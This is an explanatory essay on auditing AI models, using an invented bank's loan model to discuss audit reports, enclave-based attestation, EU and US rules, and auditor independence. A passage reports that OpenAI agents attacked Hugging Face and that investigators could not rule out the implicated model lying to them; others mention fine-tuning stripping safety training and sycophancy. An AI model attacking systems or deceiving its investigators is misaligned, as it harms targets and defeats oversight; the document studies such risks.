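A rating of "medium" is only meaningful if the plan defines it. Here, "high" could mean that the bank should stop using the model, "medium" that it may continue with extra checks, and "low" that no action is needed before the next audit. The auditor can justify the rating by working out the consequences if the true accuracy were at the unfavourable end of the interval, 0.773. The model would then make 227 errors per 1,000 applicants, 27 more than the 200 that the claim allows. That is a reason for more checks but probably not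 for withdrawing the model.

The auditor should say that collecting 5,900 outcomes could take years and might still not settle the question. The bank might do better to make a new claim about defaults within 12 months of a loan, which would need a new plan and unscored cases.

### A summary for the regulator

The experts in Staufer and colleagues' interviews reported that evaluation reports mostly assume technical readers, while policymakers have little time and often read them only at a high level. The auditor can write a one-page summary for the regulator and keep the detail in a technical file. For the loan model, the summary might read:

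> The auditor could not confirm the bank's claim that its model makes the right prediction for at least 80% of current loan applicants. The model was right about 405 of the 500 applicants whose outcomes are known, or 81%, but with so small a group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 84%. Nobody knows how accurate the model is for applicants the bank rejected. The bank may keep using the model if a loan officer reviews borderline cases. This conclusion expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if the bank changes the model or its sources of data.

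The summary leaves out the PSI and the KS distance because they did not decide the verdict, and a regulator might take "significant drift" to mean that the model had failed. The technical file has both, along with the income bands behind them, the plan, the code, the run manifest, the row for each applicant, and the logs of failed runs. Each sentence of the summary should include the number of the finding it comes from.

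A summary shouldn't be more favourable than the full file. For example, "The model's accuracy of 81% exceeded the bank's minimum of 80%" is true, but a regulator who read only that sentence would wrongly think the model had passed.

### Model cards, audit cards and software inventories

Several standard documents overlap with an audit report. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's intended uses, data, performance and limitations. Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card to describe the audit itself. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets, software and tools that make up a system. Owotogbe and colleagues, who studied robustness tools, want this inventory to also include the tools used to test the system.

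| Document | What it contains | What a reviewer of the loan audit would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, training and test data, performance by group, caveats | Who ran the tests, with what access and for whose money |
| Audit card | The auditors, scope, methods, access and resources, integrity of the process, and review | The raw outputs behind each score |
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets, software and tools, with their versions | Whether the system works |

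An audit card also has to state the audit's justifications, assumptions and limitations. For the loan model, one assumption would be that the 500 applicants with known outcomes resemble the other 9,500. An auditor could add the card's contents to an existing report or model card instead of writing a separate document.

Developers and auditors often leave this information out. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published from 2023 to early 2025, and scored each part of the audit card from 0 (missing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.86. Eighteen reports discussed limitations, ten of them only minimally. Seven specified the auditors' access or resources, and three gave any details of how the company chose the auditors, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None stated the conditions under which its results would expire.

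Five of the documents were developers' own model or system cards, which averaged 0.78. None of the five gave any information about the integrity of the process. Outside evaluators did not consistently do better. Three reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, scored between 0.78 and 0.89, while Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 received the highest score, 1.44. Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reports from the same company can differ widely in how thorough they are.

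These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. A report could get full marks for the outside-review part by stating that there had been no outside review and explaining why. All 20 reports also came out before the audit card, so they show what auditors omit without a template, but not whether a template would make auditors more thorough.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

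A complete report could still describe the wrong model, because the bank might have given the auditor a carefully tuned version and kept using another. A reviewer who can compute the fingerprint of the model in use can detect this by comparing it with the one in the report. However, a match doesn't show that the results are real, because anybody can type a genuine fingerprint next to invented results.

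A digital signature lets reviewers detect later changes to the report. The auditor signs the report with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one digit has changed. The signature proves who issued the numbers but not that they are correct.

The auditor can also enter the signed plan and results in a public log from which no one can remove entries. This prevents the auditor from quietly dropping a bad result after logging it, but it doesn't reveal runs that the auditor never logged.

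Trusted hardware connects the result to the run itself. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to audit a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions:

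1. The enclave starts up with publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. They then encrypt the model and the tests so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the tests.
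4. It signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and publishes this record in a public log.
5. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. It signs each answer, so the user can prove which audited model produced it.

The last step would help a loan applicant who disputed a rejection, because it would show whether the audited model had made the prediction.

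Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on as many ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). They write in their introduction that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by these figures it costs about 48 times as much, and 21.7 is the ratio for the ordinary processor. They expect GPUs with their own enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Cost would hardly matter for the loan model, which needs only a few multiplications per applicant.

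A more serious problem was the enclave's limited memory, which forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed copy answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU. In the design, an enclave also certifies that it made the compressed copy from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues argue that a developer can then use the full model and treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. The gap of 7.5 percentage points is a reason to doubt this, though part of it may come from a difference in how much text the two versions could process at once.

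The method also requires everyone to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the audit on hardware from several companies would let each reader choose which one to trust, but then a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

Even perfect hardware proves only which code ran on which files. If the auditor's `predict` function passed incomes to the model in dollars instead of thousands, the enclave would still sign the resulting 90% accuracy figure, with no indication of a problem. The protocol also releases only one overall result, so a reviewer couldn't trace it to individual cases. An auditor could address this by having the enclave also publish a fingerprint of the row-by-row results, and giving the rows themselves only to the regulator.

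### What European law requires

If the bank also lent in the European Union, its model would be subject to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover credit assessment. Article 15 requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently. Article 11, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date.

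The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. In its original form, the annex contains nine items, several of which an audit could help to fill:

| What Annex IV requires | What the loan audit could supply |
|---|---|
| The system's version and the versions of relevant software | The run manifest |
| Test procedures, data and metrics, with logs and all test reports, dated and signed | The plan, the stored results and the signed report |
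| Accuracy for the groups on which the bank will use the system | Results for subgroups such as recent graduates |
| Why the metrics suit the system | The plan's reasons for choosing accuracy |
| A plan for monitoring the system in use | Dates for scheduled audits, and the expiry conditions |

The annex also requires an account of where the training data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them. The bank has to supply this, since the auditor can't.

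The requirement to include all test reports should make it harder for a provider to keep only the good ones. The item on metrics would also be awkward for this bank, because a program that approved everybody could meet the bank's accuracy claim. But Annex IV has no item for the margin of error, the auditor's access or the auditor's interests, so a bank could fill in every item and still leave out much of what a reviewer needs to judge the score of 0.81.

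These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the compliance date for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The December 2027 date applies to credit assessment, among other uses, according to the National Law Review. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Those sections include Articles 11 and 15.

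The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. The amendment also simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Once the rules apply, a provider that breaches its obligations could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

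### What US bank supervisors expect

The US guidance issued in April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is much less specific. Its two sentences on documentation say that adequate documentation helps to keep operations going and to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but they don't list what it should contain. The guidance is non-binding, though a footnote states that supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, says it is expected to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

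The guidance acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a product it buys, such as the credit bureau's score, but still expects the bank to learn how the product works and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. The loan report could therefore include a check of whether applicants with low bureau scores defaulted more often, even though nobody at the bank has seen the bureau's formula.

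This guidance covers the loan model but not the bank's chat assistant, because the guidance excludes generative AI. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for such tools. An article in the trade newspaper American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the risks themselves, especially with AI agents. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Until they issue more definite guidance, a bank could voluntarily use the same report structure for its assistant.

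### What to withhold, and from whom

A report detailed enough for a reviewer may also be useful to a competitor or a fraudster. Suppose the auditor changed the stated incomes and rents on 30 applications from people who later defaulted, and the model approved 24 of them. The bank's supervisors need to know the exact changes, but publishing them before the bank starts checking payslips would show people how to get a loan dishonestly. The public version could give the success rate and withhold the method until the bank has fixed the problem. It should also set a date for publishing the method, or the bank could keep the weakness secret by never fixing it.

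`rows.csv` contains only each applicant's predicted probability and outcome, but a reviewer who also had the applications could use the probabilities to work out the model's weights, as an auditor with black-box access can. Rounding the probabilities would not help much, because the rounding errors largely average out over 500 applicants. The bank should therefore protect `rows.csv` and the applications together as carefully as the model. The applications are also personal data, so a reviewer may have to inspect them on the bank's premises.

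Test questions need protection for a different reason. If the auditor published the questions for the chat assistant, a developer could train the next version on the answers, and the next audit would overstate the assistant's accuracy. The auditor could publish a few examples and keep the rest private for later audits.

Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction as a simple and familiar way to protect sensitive details, but do not say who should see the full version. A bank could also use redaction to hide embarrassing results. To limit this, the auditor can mark each redaction, give the reason for it, name who has seen the full text, and state whether the redacted part affects the verdict. The verdict, the number of cases and the list of failed tests reveal little to a competitor, so the bank would need an unusually good reason to remove them.

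The auditor can also publish a fingerprint of each redacted passage, so that a court that later obtains the passage can confirm that nobody has rewritten it. However, a reader may be able to guess a short passage from its fingerprint. If the passage is a whole-dollar amount below $10,000, for example, a reader can compute the fingerprint of every such amount and find the match almost instantly. To prevent this, the auditor can add a long random code to the passage before computing the fingerprint, and keep the code secret along with the passage.

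## What makes an audit independent, and does independence make it reliable?

An auditor with reasons to please the bank whose model it is auditing can still write a complete, well-documented report. An audit's independence depends on who chooses the tests, who pays, what access the auditor has, and who controls publication. A problem with any one of these can make the audit misleading, even if the other three are sound.

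### Four conditions that can fail separately

If the bank lets an unpaid outsider test only its claim of 0.80 accuracy, the outsider could honestly confirm that claim for a useless model, such as the program that approves everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, instead of validating those a company has selected.

A fixed fee keeps an auditor's pay for each audit from depending on the verdict, but the auditor can still lose future work by reporting a failure. Suppose a bank pays a fixed $50,000 for each annual audit and usually keeps an auditor for ten years. An auditor who reports a failure in the first year and loses the client gives up the $450,000 it could have expected over the next nine years. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good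 relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The need for access can influence an auditor in the same way as a fee. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Even an auditor who charges nothing depends on the company if it can refuse the next request for access. Outsiders who don't need permission are freer to criticise, but they usually know the least about the system.

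A company that chooses which audits to publish can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the bank hires ten auditors, gives each a different sample of loans, and publishes only the reports it likes. If the model's true accuracy is exactly 0.80, each auditor has about a 2.5% chance of reaching "supported" by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff.

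Even an audit that meets all four conditions can be wrong. Like the Python and R programs, unconnected auditors who all used the bank's export of outcomes would share any mistake in it.

### Why queries alone are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal failures, but an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so without further assumptions, good answers on those inputs can't rule out failures on the rest.

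An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble telling which component produced a result. If the bank's chat assistant refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a filter in front of it. Unless the auditor can test the model without the filter, they won't know how it responds when somebody gets past the filter.

An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to find adversarial inputs, or alter a network's internal values to look for failures that are hard to trigger from outside. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Developers train language models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training and reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not.

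Casper and colleagues also hope that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, a capable model would probably encode such a plain statement, and a classifier might fail because it was too weak to detect it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

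With the developer's documents, the auditor can see what has already been tested and spend their time on something else. Training data may also show where a fault came from, which queries seldom do.

The table shows what each kind of access adds. The last column largely follows Casper and colleagues, who do not cover drift. The other columns apply the same reasoning to the tests in earlier sections.

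| Access | Drift | Degradation | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries and answers | Changes in a hosted model's answers to fixed prompts | Accuracy on labelled cases the auditor supplies; effects of noise or missing values | Manual attacks, transfer attacks, trial-and-error searches |
| Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Smaller changes in a hosted model | Calibration; estimates of accuracy without outcomes | Searches guided by the probabilities |
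| White-box: weights, gradients and internal values | Shifts in a network's internal values on new inputs | Tracing errors to parts of the network | PGD and other gradient attacks; attacks on internal values; fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box: data, code and documents | Comparing reference and current applications | Accuracy over time, from logged predictions and outcomes; checks for leakage | Searching training data for poisoning; setting a realistic budget |

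White-box access also permits the black-box and grey-box tests. Outside-the-box access by itself doesn't let the auditor query the model at all.

For the loan audit, the bank's data matter more than the model's internals, since an auditor can't tell from the weights whether incomes have changed since 2024. The weights matter much more for a large neural network, because gradient attacks, which use the weights, usually find errors that other searches miss.

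Some companies have resisted deeper access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as auditing a system's inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying its performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right, since auditors can't determine a model's accuracy just by reading its code, but that is a reason to let them query the model as well as see the code.

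*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work for any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum need not be enough. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because a developer could treat an auditor's queries differently from users'.

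### Protecting the model from the auditor

Developers object that deeper access could leak their weights and trade secrets. A leak could also harm the public if it gave criminals a dangerous model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

The technical option is an interface that runs the auditor's white-box tests on the developer's computers without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor can also write tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. The interface needs careful design because some outputs reveal the weights indirectly. If the bank's interface returned each weight multiplied by the applicant's feature, an auditor could divide −2 by an income of 50 to recover the weight, −0.04. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to challenge particular requests before an adjudicator. Unless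 the adjudicator is independent of the developer, the developer could use this process to block an awkward test.

Auditors can also work on site, in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites in person. On-site work is expensive, but it gives auditors more freedom than access through an interface.

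The legal option is to copy the rules for financial auditors. Their contracts limit what they may disclose, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. They are less sure that, without outside legal enforcement, confidentiality agreements would restrain visiting auditors as well as they restrain employees.

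*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then also depend on the summary, and would have to check that it left out nothing important. The secure enclaves described earlier avoid this problem for tests that a program can run, but they can't replace an interview or a judgement about a document.

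### Should companies choose and pay their verifiers?

Several proposals would create a market of private verifiers licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has promoted another. In Fathom's version, the government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licenses independent verifiers to check that the systems achieve them. Developers who volunteer for certification receive partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

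The best argument for this arrangement is that governments lack the staff to test advanced AI and cannot update their methods as quickly as the technology changes. Competing verifiers could hire specialists and develop better tests. Freedman also argues that having elected officials decide how much risk to accept, while verifiers measure it, would insulate facts from politics. A new government could then change the standard without changing the measurements.

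In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl replies that the United States has already tried something similar with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had certified the agencies, but they would have lost customers immediately by being strict, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten their survival.

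Scholl also doubts that private testing would stay out of politics, writing that vaccines are politically disputed even though they are safe. He doesn't expect buyers to demand strict verifiers either. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, but the buyer of an AI system may be unaffected by the harm it does to others. Some buyers might prefer a lenient verifier, because the developer could then spend more on features.

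The comparison with rating agencies is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose each system that a careful verifier approves has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, while each system that a lax verifier approves has a 1% chance. If each verifier has one client, 99% of the careful verifiers and 90% of the lax ones will have had no disasters after ten years. A regulator could hardly tell them apart by results, so the threat of losing a licence would do little to deter lax verification. The comparison is weaker for the loan model, because defaults are common and become known within a few years, so a regulator could compare an auditor's past verdicts with what borrowers did.

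California's law also differs from the proposal that Scholl criticises. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Verifiers therefore still have an incentive to win repeat business. But the law does not protect certified companies from lawsuits. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. A certificate is therefore worth less to developers than under Fathom's plan, so they have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire a verifier at all.

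Scholl's evidence is a reason to stop companies from choosing their verifiers, but not necessarily to give up on private verification. The state could assign verifiers instead. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but the state could preserve some competition by giving verifiers models with planted faults and assigning more work to those that find the most. His point about vaccines also applies to government testing, which politicians could influence more directly.

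Funding for audits could also come from other sources. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic has also endorsed. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), expects insurers to demand audits before they sell policies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer has a better incentive than a developer because it pays when the audited system fails, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one.

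### What happened in New York

New York City is one of the few places where legislators have required independent audits of algorithms and outsiders have studied the results. Its hiring law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. These audits measure fairness, not drift or resistance to attack. They typically use the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8.

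For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers, those without an audit report, did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool falls within the law's scope. A missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply.

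The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called enforcement "ineffective" in his December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of his recommendations.

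Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed some of the published audits in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the areas that need attention. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The study and the Comptroller's review show that requiring audits to be independent achieves little if the company can decide that it needs no audit and the regulator rarely checks. Both measured compliance and enforcement, so they can't show whether independent auditors reach more accurate verdicts than a company's own staff.

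### An inquiry that relied on its subject

Even a critical auditor can struggle to be independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for the work, worth about $400,000. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

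A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Disclosing these problems lets readers discount the findings, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable. A model from another developer could have read a sample of the same messages, and people could have checked the cases where the two models disagreed.

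### Rules for auditors in late 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two auditor laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations. The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. The agency must also set procedures for suspending verifiers. Each verifier will report annually on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The law does not require any company to undergo an audit.

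The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a system needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would probably not cover a voluntary audit of the loan model's accuracy.

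Newsom has since ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and commissioned a report from the Government Operations Agency, which four outside experts, including Hadfield, advised. The report, published in November 2026, recommends replacing voluntary audits with mandatory testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under its recommendations, the state would license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies, which would address much of Scholl's objection. Verifiers would also have to get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

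The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the 85-page report aims to keep audits from becoming "regulatory theater". Its recommendations need legislation and cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not help applicants to the invented bank. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to assess other harms later.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models merely for show, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The New York evidence supports both concerns, since the city's law was mandatory but easy to avoid.

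The European Union has appointed a public scientific panel of 60 independent experts instead of relying only on private auditors. The panel, established on 1 June 2026, can warn the European Commission about a dangerous general-purpose model, which allows the Commission to investigate. But the panel doesn't check credit models. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems outside biometrics can assess their own compliance, so the loan model would not need an independent audit.

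Voluntary standards cover some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so it would not establish that the bank's model was 80% accurate.

On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three assessment schemes, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes:

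| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives | Use to the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Documentation, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data | For now, preparation for EU certification | None |
| Language-model applications | The finished application, including its prompts and retrieval system | An evaluation of its results and weaknesses | Could test the chat assistant |
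| Risk management | How well the company identifies and controls one product's risks | A certificate and a technical report | Could review the loan model's controls, but not settle the accuracy claim |

BSI can't yet issue the formal EU certificate for biometric systems because the authorities have not designated it to do so. A customer who sees BSI's name on a product therefore needs to know which scheme the product went through.

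In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would make such differences explicit. Level 1 is the best current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, and the assurance would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers, but acknowledges that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

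The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so a low-level audit could still find a serious fault, and a high-level one could still miss something. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a body to audit the auditors, waiting periods before people move between companies and audit firms, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits. AVERI's own funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers.
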